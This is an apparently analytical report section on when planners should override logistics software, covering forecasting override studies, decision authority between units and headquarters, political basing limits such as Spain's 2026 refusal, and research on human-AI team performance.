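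In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025) asked people online to predict demand for 20 products after showing them an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended to give the algorithm the same weight whether or not they had valuable information of their own, which the researchers call naïve advice weighting. As a result, they followed the algorithm too closely when they knew more and not closely enough when they didn't, which raised their prediction error by 20 to 61 percent. In a further experiment, the researchers steered people away from averaging and towards adjusting the algorithm's prediction only for information it lacked, which cut the error by 34 percent.

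The wording of the question can encourage this. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* recommends asking people how much to adjust the algorithm's forecast for information it lacks, instead of asking for their own forecast. The paper proves in a simplified model that this gives more accurate predictions, because people's judgements contain random error. Someone who forecasts the whole quantity adds that error to the parts the algorithm already handles well. The ceasefire planner would start from 450 and ask how much of that firing will no longer happen.

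Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people checking facts gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in the precision of their own information. The best policy in that setting was to let the AI decide the cases where its confidence was high and leave the uncertain ones to people. A logistics staff should be careful about copying this policy. A program with no record of a port closure may assign very high confidence to a route through the port. If the staff sorted cases by the program's confidence, the planner who knew about the closure would not review that route.

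### What happened when firms let staff override

In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) used company records to compare forecasts with what customers then bought. They collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four firms in Britain: a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. On average, staff changed 75 percent of the software's forecasts. At the three firms other than the retailer, these changes reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points, a modest gain for so much work. The drug company alone held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of managers' time.

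Large changes to forecasts tended to improve accuracy, while small ones made little difference or did harm. Downward changes helped much more than upward ones, and over a third of the upward changes at these three firms were made when the forecast should have been lowered. If the firms had allowed only downward changes, the improvement would have been more than 20 points. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), a later peer-reviewed analysis, reports the same pattern for size and direction.

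Fildes and Goodwin think large changes did well because forecasters dared to make them only when they had reliable news. Forecasters often seemed to make small changes to show that they were doing their jobs. If so, a minimum size for overrides would not work for long, because staff could make their changes bigger. A better rule is to ask staff for the reason for each override. In a survey of 149 forecasters, 69 percent of companies claimed to record reasons, but none of the four firms the researchers observed did so effectively.

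The advice to distrust upward changes needs care in a military setting. Fildes and Goodwin blame such changes on optimism among sales and marketing staff, who hope a promotion will work. An artillery battalion has a different motive, because a high forecast brings it more shells. The retailer in their study is a closer comparison. Its upward changes seemed to double the average error, from 32 to 65 percent, until the researchers realised that staff were often estimating a level that sales would seldom exceed, rather than likely sales, so that the shelves wouldn't empty. A planner who changes 450 shells to 600 may be doing the same. She should record 450 as the expected use and 150 as the reserve, because a colleague who takes 600 as the forecast may add a second reserve.

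Overrides seem to help most where the software has little past data to learn from. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, tested this at a retailer of car spare parts. Overrides significantly reduced profitability overall, but the merchants did better than the software on products whose sales were still growing and worse on mature and declining ones. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports that managers at another large retailer improved forecasts when past data were limited or conditions were very uncertain, and made them worse when they were under pressure from interested parties or had misaligned incentives.

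Of the commercial studies, the one on car parts is closest to military supply. By analogy, planners' changes should be most useful for a newly introduced aircraft and least useful for a truck that has been in service for 30 years. The analogy is weaker for shortages, because a missing part may ground a squadron's aircraft, while a shop loses only a sale. An override that wastes a shop's money could therefore be sensible for a squadron. Military planners also get feedback more slowly, because some weapon parts take years to arrive.

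Staff also depart from a plan because it is awkward to carry out. At Alibaba's warehouses in China, a program tells workers which items to pack in which box and in what order. In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8 percent of packages, and that these departures increased packing time. Sun and colleagues distinguish between workers departing because they have information and a better solution and workers departing because the instructions are complicated.

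Sun and colleagues then changed the algorithm to allow for what the workers do, and the company randomly assigned orders to the old or new version. Among the packages the new version targeted, workers moved 23.8 percent to a larger box, down from 29.5 percent, and average packing time fell by 4.5 percent. These improvements did not require persuading workers to follow the algorithm. An override that people repeat every day probably means the model is missing a constraint. If army loaders keep calling for an extra truck because the software assumes perfectly stacked pallets, the staff should correct the pallet size in the model.

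Habit alone can keep people from following good advice, even when their pay depends on the result. The clothing chain Zara introduced software to recommend price cuts in its clearance sales, and a 2008 trial in two countries raised clearance revenue by 5.8 percent. Yet in the winter sale of 2010, managers whose bonuses rose with revenue accepted the recommended price only 61.0 percent of the time in countries where Zara owned the shops, and 46.4 percent where franchises owned them. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, analyzed 374,366 observations from seven sales campaigns to find out why.

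Before the software arrived, managers cut a price when the stock seemed unlikely to sell out by the end of the sale. The software sometimes recommended keeping the price, because unsold stock can be worth accepting if total revenue is higher. Many managers cut the price anyway. The software's median recommended cut for a week was zero, while the managers' median cut was about 20 percent. In countries with company-owned shops, managers were 2.3 percent more likely to reject a recommendation for each extra week the stock would take to sell. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca conclude that the managers were still following their old rule, partly because their weekly screens showed stock and sales speed more prominently than revenue. When Zara added a revenue figure and later a benchmark to compare it with, the franchises' acceptance rate rose by 9.5 percentage points.

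The trial suggests that the software's prices were better on average, but it doesn't show that any particular override was a mistake. Some managers surely knew about a heatwave or a rival's sale. The data also suggest that workload affects how often managers override the software. When they had more prices to set, managers of Zara's own shops rejected more recommendations, while franchise managers showed a weak tendency to accept more.

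Habit can affect when people order as well as how much. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) describes a field experiment in which shop managers kept postponing orders that the system recommended and rushed to order when it recommended nothing. A supply sergeant who reorders when a shelf looks empty would do the same, and her unit would get the same goods at worse times.

All these firms sell things in peacetime, usually in large numbers, and learn within weeks or months what customers wanted. None of their planners faced an enemy trying to make the forecast wrong. Their records are good evidence that people override too often when they have no news, but weaker evidence of how useful a planner's news is in a war, when it may change every hour.

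### Expert rules on a carrier deck

In an experiment reported in *Comparing the Performance of Expert User Heuristics and an Integer Linear Program*, Ryan, Banerjee and colleagues (2013) compared experienced judgement directly with an optimiser. Deck supervisors on American aircraft carriers have to reschedule quickly when a launch catapult breaks or an aircraft springs a leak, and at the time of the study they did so without computer support. The researchers consulted more than two dozen experienced Navy personnel and distilled their practice into nine rules of thumb, such as changing the schedule as little as possible and spreading work evenly. They also built the optimiser, an integer program that minimised the time aircraft needed to finish their tasks.

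A single operator then handled three simulated emergencies, applying the expert rules in some runs and the program in others, with 30 runs of each. Of the 17 performance measures across the three emergencies, the expert rules did better on 11, the program did better on 3, and the other 3 showed no significant difference. Most of the differences were small. Total mission length never differed by much more than a minute, in missions lasting over half an hour.

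The reasons for the differences are more useful than the score. When a catapult failed, the program and the expert rules both split the waiting aircraft evenly between the two that still worked, but the program's plan made the crew work about a minute longer each. The expert rules came from years of watching people walk across a deck. The program used average arrival times for crew members and ignored where they were standing, which is probably why its plan took them longer.

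In the hardest case, a supervisor wanted two extra aircraft launched while others were landing, and one of the aircraft in the air was leaking fuel. The rules moved the leaking aircraft to the front of the queue, which pushed those ahead of it back one place. The program reordered almost every aircraft but moved the leaking one up by only one place. Each change of place took a little time, which the program didn't account for, and together these delays wiped out the benefit of its plan. The Coast Guard's scheduling program had also put no penalty on changes.

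In the third case, one of the aircraft coming in to land had a fuel leak. The expert rules moved it forward 11 places in the landing order, while the program moved it forward one. The program finished the mission about a minute sooner (54.4 minutes against 55.5) but left a thinner safety margin. Ryan and colleagues saw no major increase in safety violations from this and suggest that experts may have more leeway than they believe. That may be true, but 30 runs are too few to tell. The extra places guard against rare accidents, and one with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in each run would most likely not appear in 30.

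The experiment has other limits. Naval staff who reviewed the simulation considered it accurate, but nobody formally validated it because the Navy had published no detailed data to compare it with. The program had to produce a schedule in about half a second on a laptop of the time, and today's optimisers could include more of what it left out. Above all, the study compares two ways of making a whole plan and doesn't test whether a supervisor who saw the program's schedule would have recognised which parts to change. Ryan and colleagues propose adding the experts' rules to the program as constraints or objectives, which would preserve much of the experts' knowledge without relying on somebody to remember it in an emergency.

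People who supervise an automated scheduler may also do better if they trust it less. In *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Clare, Cummings and Repenning gave three groups different impressions of a scheduling algorithm before simulated missions in which one person oversaw several unmanned vehicles. People who often played computer games were more inclined to trust the automation too much. Gamers primed to trust it less performed 10 percent better than gamers primed to trust it more. The result concerns people who started out too trusting, so it gives no reason to lower the trust of a planner who already rejects most recommendations. Because it measures mission performance, it also doesn't show whether the warier gamers overrode the scheduler more often or just chose better moments to do so.

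An operator can sometimes improve a schedule by changing the algorithm's priorities instead of editing the schedule by hand. Clare, Cummings and colleagues point out in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* that such algorithms typically pursue only the goals their designers thought of, with fixed weights. If the operator can change the weights and run the program again, the new plan will still respect all the other limits, which a hand edit may not. For example, if the trucks carry 1,500 shells in total, a planner who raises one battalion's share from 700 to 900 takes 200 from other units, and she ought to see which ones before she approves the change.

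### Who should be allowed to override

A battalion running short of supplies and the headquarters that controls the trucks may disagree about whether to change a plan. Waller (2026), in *The Army doesn't need better logistics AI. It needs better decision architecture*, argues for giving the decision to a central cell. He imagines a brigade spread over 200 kilometres whose fuel use jumps after an unplanned move. Two battalions send separate emergency requests over a bad connection. Headquarters responds with urgent convoys, which use up scarce transport and are easier for an enemy to spot, and faster software would only make it send them sooner.

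Waller takes his remedy from retail, where suppliers took over restocking from individual shops some decades ago because they could see demand across the whole network. He says that inventories fell and service improved. His article is an opinion piece without military data, and retail suppliers don't have to deal with an enemy jamming their communications. But a simple numerical example can reproduce the mechanism he describes.

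Suppose three battalions each need 400 shells and the trucks can carry 1,500. Two of them ask for 600 to be safe and the third asks for 400, so the requests total 1,600. If headquarters cuts every request by the same proportion, the two that padded their requests get about 562 each and the honest one gets 375. The honest battalion is short even though there were enough shells for everybody, and next time it will ask for 600 as well.

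The break-even rule explains why a battalion acting alone tends to ask too often. Suppose a battalion suspects a fuel shortage. If the shortage is real and no emergency convoy comes, the battalion loses 10 hours of operations. Sending the convoy takes trucks from a neighbour, which then loses 5 hours whether or not the shortage is real. If the battalion counts only its own losses, it should ask for the convoy at the slightest suspicion. For the brigade as a whole, the convoy is worth sending only if the chance of a real shortage is above one half.

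The reply to Waller is that headquarters may not know how likely the shortage is. He accepts that forward units see consumption first. If a battalion that was firing 300 shells a day doubled its rate this morning, a central record that is six hours old still shows the old rate. A planner 200 kilometres away who refuses the battalion's request as excessive will be wrong. A sound decision needs both the battalion, which can best judge how likely the shortage is, and headquarters, which can best judge what other units would lose because of the convoy.

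That suggests dividing authority according to what each level can see. A battalion should be able to correct facts about itself, such as its stock, its rate of fire and the state of the road outside its camp, and the software should use those corrections at once. It should not be able to change its share of the trucks, because any extra trucks would come from another unit. Headquarters decides the shares but should have to give a reason for overruling a count made by people who can see the shells. A battalion can still pad its reported rate of fire as easily as its request, but a later delivery or inspection can expose the false figure.

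Both levels also need a rule for when the connection fails. Waller wants limits agreed beforehand for units at the edge of the network. For example, a battalion that has heard nothing for 12 hours might draw up to one day's supply from the nearest forward stock and report it when it can. The total also needs a limit, since several cut-off units may draw on the same depot. Waller suggests starting with a trial on one family of repair parts or one kind of medical supply, and judging it by how ready the units are instead of by how little stock they hold. The trial should also record how often the central cell refused a request that turned out to be right, since central control takes the decision away from the people who saw the shortage first.

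## Political limits on where forces and supplies can go

Governments, parliaments and courts set many of the limits on a logistics plan, and they can change those limits after supplies have arrived. A battalion and its headquarters can agree on who gets the trucks, but neither can decide whether a foreign government will open a port.

### Who decides what

| Limit | What the planner needs to know | Who settles it |
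|---|---|---|
| Access | May we use this base or port, and for how much stock? | The host government |
| Overflight | May our aircraft cross this airspace? | The government of every country on the route |
| Permitted missions | Does the permission cover combat, or only transit and relief? | The host government, often after lawyers on both sides have argued over the agreement |
| Alliance commitments | Which stock have we promised to keep for an ally? | Political leaders |
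| Domestic law | Do our own laws allow this move? | Legislatures and courts, with legal advisers briefing the commander |
| Signals | What will an adversary conclude if it sees the move? | Political leaders, with advice from diplomats and intelligence staff |

A commander chooses among the options that these people leave open. She can ask them to reconsider, but she can't grant the permission herself.

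Some of these limits are easy to write as numbers. A host country may allow only 40 containers, for example, and alliance commitments can be just as exact. In *Evaluation of Options for Overseas Combat Support Basing*, Amouzegar, McGarvey and colleagues (2006) worked out where the US Air Force should store equipment abroad, and they set aside all the equipment it needed for Korea so that their program couldn't send it elsewhere. The signal a deployment sends is much harder to quantify. Refuelling aircraft parked within reach of an adversary may deter or provoke it, and a program that minimises delivery time doesn't account for either effect.

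People the planners never spoke to may decide whether forces can enter a country. In 2003 the Turkish government asked its parliament to admit American troops for the invasion of Iraq, and parliament did not approve.

### Spain and the Iran war

In early 2026 at least 15 American aerial refueling tankers were at Rota naval base and Morón air base in southern Spain. The Pentagon had sent them to put pressure on Iran during negotiations, according to Kurdistan24's *Spain Denies U.S. Access to Airspace and Military Bases for Iran Operations*, which relays reporting by the newspaper El País. Washington also asked informally about stationing B-52 and B-1 bombers in Spain, ready to destroy Iranian missile launchers if Iran attacked NATO bases or allies. Spanish officials replied that they couldn't take part without a mandate from a body such as the United Nations, NATO or the European Union. The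 Americans dropped the idea and never made a formal request. A database of formal refusals would therefore omit this case, and a forecast based on it would overestimate Spain's willingness to cooperate.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. Spain refused to let its bases at Rota and Morón be used for the war, and the American tankers there left within about two days. Flight-tracking data in dennews.bg's *Испания отпрати американските самолети и техника* show some flying from Morón to Ramstein in Germany and three from Rota to Istres in southern France, while others stopped broadcasting their positions. Margarita Robles, Spain's defence minister, suggested that the Americans had moved the aircraft because they knew they couldn't support the attacks from Spain. If she is right, Spain refused the mission but didn't order the tankers out, and American commanders chose to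 move them where they would be more useful.

AFP's *EU says 'ready' to defend interests after Trump Spain threat* (2026) reports that President Trump threatened on 3 March to end all trade with Spain, and that Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez answered the next day that his position was "no to war". Mediaite's *Spain Closes Its Airspace to Any US Planes Involved in Iran War* quotes Trump claiming that the United States could use the bases regardless: "We could just fly in and use it". A planner shouldn't delete a constraint because of a remark like that, since the permission was Spain's to give and the tankers had already gone.

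On 30 March Robles confirmed that the refusal covered Spanish airspace as well as the bases, Daily Sabah reported. The ban applied even to American aircraft flying from Britain or France, except in emergencies. Robles said American forces had known about the ban from the beginning. Sánchez had told parliament that Spain had rejected every flight plan connected with the war, including those for refuelling flights, according to The Aviationist (2026). Planners may therefore have had to obey the airspace ban weeks before the public heard of it, and software that relied on news reports for access information would have been out of date.

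Spain still allowed other American activity. The bases at Rota and Morón continued to support the roughly 80,000 US troops in Europe. Spanish controllers in Seville gave navigation support to B-2 bombers on their way to Iran because the aircraft stayed in the international airspace of the Strait of Gibraltar. A model with a single yes-or-no entry for Spain would therefore be wrong with either value.

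Britain then agreed to let the Americans fly bombers from RAF Fairford, a base in England. The Indian Express says that the agreement covered only "defensive missions" against Iranian missiles aimed at Gulf states and British bases. Whether bombing a launcher counts as defensive depends on what the permission means, which planners cannot determine from flight data. Bombers from Fairford also had to cross France and refuel on reaching the Mediterranean, or go round through the Strait of Gibraltar. Army Recognition, a trade website rather than an Air Force source, estimates that routes became 25 to 35 percent longer and required 30 to 50 percent more tankers.

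Even after the refusal, the US military planned to invest in Morón. Altman and Trevithick's *U.S. Expanding B-52 Bomber Capacity At Moron Air Base In Spain* (2026) reported the expansion in August, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Wilsbach Meets with Top Israeli Military Leaders in Middle East Visit* (2026) says it would add parking for up to nine more B-52s. The investment may make sense if Spain is likely to allow other missions, or if a later Spanish government is likely to take a different view. It would be a mistake if the planners had counted parking spaces without considering whether Spain would allow the missions.

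By autumn the fallback had problems too. The Air Force withdrew its bombers from Fairford while police investigated a suspected plot with links to Iran. In November it moved aircraft out of another English base, RAF Mildenhall, because of another threat. Volunteer flight-trackers counted 13 aircraft leaving for Scotland, Germany and Spain, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Air Force evacuates aircraft from a base in England* (2026). Spain was receiving American aircraft again, presumably because they were coming for shelter and not to bomb Iran.

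### What the software is reported to have done

After Spain blocked access, Transcom used AI agents to assess other airfields, according to its data chief, Ryan Samuelson. His account comes from The Vanguard USA's summary of a July 2026 magazine report. The summary gives no details of what the agents compared, which airfields they recommended or whether any commander followed the recommendations.

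Software can compare airfields by runway length, fuel, distance and parking. Parking limits how many aircraft an airfield can handle. If four fit at once and each takes three hours to unload, the field can receive at most 32 a day. But someone still has to ask the country that owns the airfield for permission, and that country may attach conditions, as Britain did.

Transcom's staff also built a tool to read diplomatic cables, the messages that embassies send home. Samuelson told Vincent that State Department cables were pouring in from the start of the war and that the command's political adviser had to make sense of them. The tool picked out and summarised the ones likely to affect Transcom, such as those about access, basing and overflight, so people didn't have to search hundreds of pages. It could also answer questions about them. Vincent doesn't say how many important cables, if any,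 it missed or misread.

Both claims come from Samuelson, so the second doesn't confirm the first. He is in a good position to know what his staff built, but he also directed the work. Neither claim implies that software chose a base. On the published evidence, the Spanish and British governments decided what to permit, American commanders moved the aircraft, and the software helped the staff read and compare.

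A summary that drops a condition can still cause a bad decision. Suppose a cable says that a ministry expects to approve cargo flights once the cabinet meets on Tuesday. If the tool reports that the country "approves cargo flights", a planner may route aircraft through it on Monday. The tool would also have presented a diplomat's report of what an official expects as a decision. A useful summary would include who gave the assurance, the date, the missions it covers and any conditions, with a link to the cable. The planner could then enter "cargo only, not before Tuesday" in the model instead of "yes".

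### Three ways to put politics in a model

In the three-site example, the best plan for 120 containers put 80 at A and 40 at B, for a total of 552 container-days. If A's host became nervous about foreign stock, planners could represent this in three ways.

| Method | What the planner enters for A | Best plan (A / B / C) | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | At most 40 containers | 40 / 60 / 20 | The chance that the host changes the limit |
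| Penalty | One extra container-day for each container | 60 / 60 / 0 | What the penalty stands for |
| Probability of denial | A 10 percent chance that delivery takes 20 days | 60 / 60 / 0 | The chance that several sites close together |

A hard constraint suits a firm rule because the program cannot break it, whatever the savings elsewhere. If the host caps stock at 40, the program moves 20 containers from A to B, which is then full, and 20 to C. The total rises about 10 percent, to 608 container-days. But the program then assigns no risk to the 40 permitted containers, although a host that has just imposed a cap may later close the site.

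A penalty suits something undesirable but allowed, such as stock whose presence annoys a neighbouring ally. If each container at A adds a penalty of one container-day, the program fills B first and puts the other 60 containers at A. This penalty would not enforce a firm cap of 40, because the program would still put 60 there. The size of the penalty is also hard to defend. A penalty of three container-days would empty A altogether, and a planner asked why they chose one instead may only be able to say that the resulting plan looked sensible.

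A probability of denial makes the assumption easier to question. Suppose stock at A takes 20 days to arrive when the host refuses access, because ships have to fetch replacements from elsewhere. If q is the chance of refusal, A's expected delivery time is

4.4(1 − q) + 20q = 4.4 + 15.6q days.

B takes 5 days, so A is worse than B once q, the chance of refusal, exceeds 0.6/15.6, or about 3.8 percent. C takes 6.6 days, so A is worse than C once q exceeds 2.2/15.6, or about 14.1 percent. The old plan is still best if q is below 3.8 percent. If q is between 3.8 and 14.1 percent, the planner should fill B and put the remaining 60 containers at A. If q is higher, she should leave A empty. The penalty of one container-day has the same effect as a 6.4 percent chance of refusal, so it can be restated as a probability that someone can dispute.

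Few people can distinguish a 3 percent chance of refusal from a 5 percent chance, so the analyst should report the thresholds as well as the plan. A diplomat who can't put a number on the host's reliability may still be confident that the risk of refusal is well above 14 percent.

She would need to know which war the planners have in mind, because a host may support one and oppose another. The overall chance of refusal isn't enough to choose between A and C. Suppose it is 15 percent. If A's host would object only to a war in the north, where A is normally quickest, A's expected time rises to 7.1 days and C is better. If the host would object only to a war in the south, A's expected time is 6.2 days and A still beats C.

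Past behaviour is a weak guide to whether a country will approve the use of its bases. Under a conservative prime minister, Spain staunchly backed the United States in the 2003 Iraq war, AFP notes. Twenty-three years later, under Pedro Sánchez, it refused the use of the same bases for the Iran war. The Indian Express attributes Sánchez's stance largely to domestic politics, since his fragile coalition depended on allies who opposed the war. That is one newspaper's reading, but it points to evidence that an analyst can look for and that a count of earlier approvals omits, such as who governs, whose support they need to stay in office and what legal basis they would demand.

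Refusals also tend to affect several bases at once. Spain's government controls access to both Rota and Morón, so if it has a 10 percent chance of refusing, planners have a 10 percent chance of losing both. If the two bases each had an independent 10 percent chance of closing, the chance of losing both would be 1 percent. A second site in the same country may help after a flood or missile strike, but it gives little protection if the government refuses access. Spain's airspace ban then lengthened routes from bases in other countries as well.

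At a 10 percent chance of refusal, the 60/60 plan takes about 658 container-days on average, but if the refusal happens it takes 1,500, or 12.5 days per container. A commander who can't accept that delay should limit how much stock depends on any one host, whatever the probability of refusal.

### What RAND's basing models did about access

Amouzegar and colleagues faced a much larger version of this problem for the US Air Force, which prepositions tents, generators, vehicles and munitions around the world because its units often deploy to airfields with little on them. RAND, the research institute where they worked, built an optimiser called ROBOT to choose the storage sites. ROBOT minimised the cost of building and running the sites and of transport for exercises and smaller deployments. Every plan had to deliver equipment on time.

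The researchers wrote five possible six-year sequences of deployments, including relief operations and shows of force, and ended each with two major wars. Then they looked for sites that did well across the sequences.

The researchers first had the program choose from all the sites, including politically doubtful ones, based on cost, distance and capacity. They then excluded sites with access problems and ran it again. The rise in cost between the two runs was the added cost of using only politically acceptable sites, which they could not have calculated if they had removed the doubtful sites at the start.

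When limited to existing sites, the program picked 11 for the baseline sequence. With a wider choice, it added five more, including Incirlik in Turkey and Balad in Iraq, and total costs fell by about 30 percent because transport became cheaper. The program repeatedly selected Iraq because transport was cheap, even though the country was in the middle of an insurgency. The researchers advised considering sites that scored worse but offered a better chance of access and stability. They also cited the loss of Turkish bases in 2003 as a reason to have several storage sites.

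The cost of avoiding a host that might refuse access varied considerably. As alternatives to Incirlik, the researchers suggested sites in Greece, Cyprus, Romania or Bulgaria, which might provide the same capability at a similar or slightly higher cost. Storing equipment on ships was much more expensive. Ships are useful if a host refuses access, but they may arrive later and still need a port that can unload them.

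ROBOT probably understates the cost of losing a site in a major war. The model required enough stock and capacity for the two wars, but its total left out wartime transport costs because the government pays for them from a different budget. Giving up a site could therefore look cheap even if it would make wartime deliveries far more expensive.

Later RAND work accounted for the possible loss of a site from the start. A doctoral dissertation, RAND's *Defining and Evaluating Reliable Options for Overseas Combat Support Basing* (2009), uses optimisation to calculate how much more the Air Force would have to spend for different levels of protection against losing sites. In *Global Combat Support Basing*, McGarvey, Tripp and colleagues (2010) claim to have found alternatives to the existing storage arrangements that lower total costs and cope better with losing a site.

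How efficient a robust plan looks depends on the plan it is compared with. Suppose the commander wants no more than a third of the 120 containers in any one country. The best plan then puts 40 at each site, for a total of 640 container-days, 16 percent more than the 552 of the plan that ignores the risk. But if an earlier war plan had left 20 containers at A and 100 at C, the current total would be 748, and the 40/40/40 plan would be safer and about 14 percent lower. McGarvey and colleagues likewise compared their alternatives with storage practices left over from the Cold War.

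Iranian strikes in 2026 closed the fuel hub that the US Navy had used in the Middle East for 25 years, forcing it to improvise. Taylor (2026), in *War on Iran forced U.S. Navy to reinvent at-sea logistics*, describes how Military Sealift Command sent commercial tankers in and out of the area continuously to refuel ships at sea. Supply ships could also help when a host government refuses access, although they still have to load somewhere. Planners should still record the risk of attack separately from the risk of refusal, because negotiation, unlike air defences, may reopen a base that a government has closed.

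In *Analysis of Global Management of Air Force War Reserve Materiel*, Lynch, DeCicco and colleagues (2021) recommended that the Air Force consider political factors when it analyses where to preposition stock. Amouzegar and colleagues had told it to do so 15 years earlier.

### Rumsfeld and the 2003 deployment schedule

Political leaders may also reject a schedule that every host country would allow. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American planners used a computerised schedule, the time-phased force and deployment data, that showed which units would go, what they would bring, how they would travel and when they had to arrive. It also linked combat brigades with the truck companies, fuel units and military police that would support them. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld declined to activate the whole schedule. He had commanders request forces in smaller packages instead, and he questioned,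 delayed or split some of the requests.

Critics, including retired generals and later Army historians, say that this broke the links between combat units and the units meant to supply them. Combat units reached Kuwait ahead of some of their supply units, and the advance on Baghdad ran short of trucks. Suppose a brigade needs 40 truckloads a day but arrives with trucks for only 25. After ten days, it is 150 truckloads behind. Whoever postponed the missing truck company may have considered the delay a small saving.

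Rumsfeld and his defenders answer that the schedule was a relic of the Cold War that could do little except send everything. The United States was still negotiating at the United Nations, and a full deployment would have signalled that it had decided on war. Sending forces in smaller groups let the president increase pressure without committing himself to war. They also point out that Baghdad fell in about three weeks, with a smaller force than earlier war plans had called for.

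The supply plan may have been unsound despite the quick victory, because the Iraqi army might have collapsed anyway. It is also unclear whether the old schedule would have prevented the truck shortage, since the speed of the advance and the length of the supply line also strained transport. Turkey's refusal disrupted the plan too, by leaving a division's equipment on ships in the Mediterranean.

The case is also an imperfect parallel for AI recommendations, because people had drawn up the schedule and the computer mostly kept track of it. Rumsfeld did know the state of the negotiations, which wasn't in the database. That could justify delaying the whole deployment, but not separating a brigade from its trucks, unless somebody had checked what the brigade would do without them. Software is good at that check. For each package, it could list the supply units left behind and the day the shortage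 would begin, and the secretary could then accept the risk or send the trucks.

### Permission taken for granted, and politics as an excuse

Software that treats permission as certain makes plans look better than they are. If A's host has a 10 percent chance of refusing access, the original 80/40 plan takes about 677 container-days on average, not the 552 that the program reports, and it takes 1,800 if the host does refuse. The program may also rank the plans wrongly, because ignoring the risk of losing access helps the best-located site most. Balad did well in RAND's model for that reason.

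If a table of restrictions has no entry for a country, a program may wrongly treat the blank as permission. It is safer to have the program stop and prompt a planner. Permissions also need an expiry date and a list of the missions they cover, so that the program doesn't apply approval for a relief flight in May to a munitions flight in August.

The opposite danger is that a leader will cite politics to avoid explaining a decision. Suppose a commander orders 60 containers moved from A to C and says only that A is "politically difficult". The ambassador may have told her something, but she may also prefer C because she used to command it or because a contractor there has influential friends. Politics is a convenient excuse because the staff have no standing to contradict it and the evidence may be secret.

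The thresholds make her claim easier to test. If loss of access is her only reason, average delivery time justifies moving stock from A to C only when the chance of refusal is above about 14 percent. Someone who knows the host can say whether a chance that high is plausible. A commander worried about the worst case can justify the move with a smaller chance, but she should give that as her reason. She should also name the government and mission, and say who gave the warning and when. If the source is secret, she can disclose it to a reviewer with the right clearance.

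Treating permission as certain seems the more urgent of the two dangers for a new system. It requires no bad faith, and it can affect every plan the program makes until somebody notices. The political excuse affects fewer decisions, but better software won't remove it and may even encourage it, since a leader who no longer has grounds to question the calculations can still cite something outside the model.

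### What the cost of a limit can tell a commander

Running the model with and without a political limit shows what the limit costs in delivery time. The cap of 40 at A costs 56 container-days. The calculation also shows where negotiation would help most. If diplomats persuade the host to accept 60 containers instead of 40, they recover 44 of the 56, because each extra container at A comes from distant C. Going from 60 to 80 recovers only 12 more, because those containers come from B, which is almost as quick. A negotiator who knows this can ask for 60 and offer little for the rest. (She had better not show the host the calculation.)

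The cap also improves the worst case, a war in the south, which takes 680 container-days under the capped plan instead of 840 under the original. A commander who fears that war most might prefer the plan with the host's cap.

None of this shows whether the cap is worth accepting. By respecting it, the United States might keep a friendly government in office or keep A open for years, and those benefits cannot be converted into container-days. RAND's *U.S. Overseas Military Posture* similarly says of American bases in general that whether some changes are advisable depends on judgements about national priorities and what the bases achieve.

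Showing the delay caused by a political limit can also distort the choice, because the limit's benefit usually has no number. Listing "56 container-days" beside "good relations" on a slide encourages people to trust the number. The staff can reduce this problem by asking the diplomats to be equally specific, for example by stating that the force would probably lose its right to refuel at A this year if it exceeded the cap. The commander would still have to decide, but she would be comparing a slower delivery with the loss of a fuel stop.

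## Displays, training and procedures that improve reliance

Putting "56 container-days" on a slide can influence a commander's choice, as can what else a planner's screen shows or leaves out. Training and staff procedures can too. A good change to any of these leads people to follow more of the software's right recommendations and reject more of its wrong ones. A change that only makes people accept more recommendations can make decisions worse.

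Adams, the invented planner, made the right final decision 178 times out of 200. If a new display led her to accept eight more recommendations, three right and five wrong, her agreement with the software would rise from 91 to 95 percent. Its vendor could present this as growing trust, but the number of right decisions would fall to 176.

### Does a person with AI beat the better of the two?

A planner and a program together will not necessarily do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone (a standard deviation measures how widely scores vary), but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone.

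The average combines two opposite results. Where people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination outperformed both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. One research team used the same screen layout for three tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. The AI alone was right 73 percent of the time on both of these tasks. On the reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, and people with the AI 69 percent. On the birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, and people with the AI 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, human review should help most with matters that planners know well, such as the state of a road, and least with calculations that the software does better.

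The pattern has held up in newer studies. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss when limited to its studies from 2022–23, which might have meant the shortfall was disappearing. An update in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI (systems that produce content such as text or images), almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The shortfall is the less certain figure, because only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

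These averages may not apply to a headquarters. The 2024 paper warns that the tasks researchers choose may not resemble practical uses of AI, and a planner often has news that the software lacks. But a force that believes its reviewers improve the plans should test the software alone, the planners alone and the two together. Even if law or policy requires a person to decide, comparing the combined results with those of the software alone shows how much the review improves or worsens the plans.

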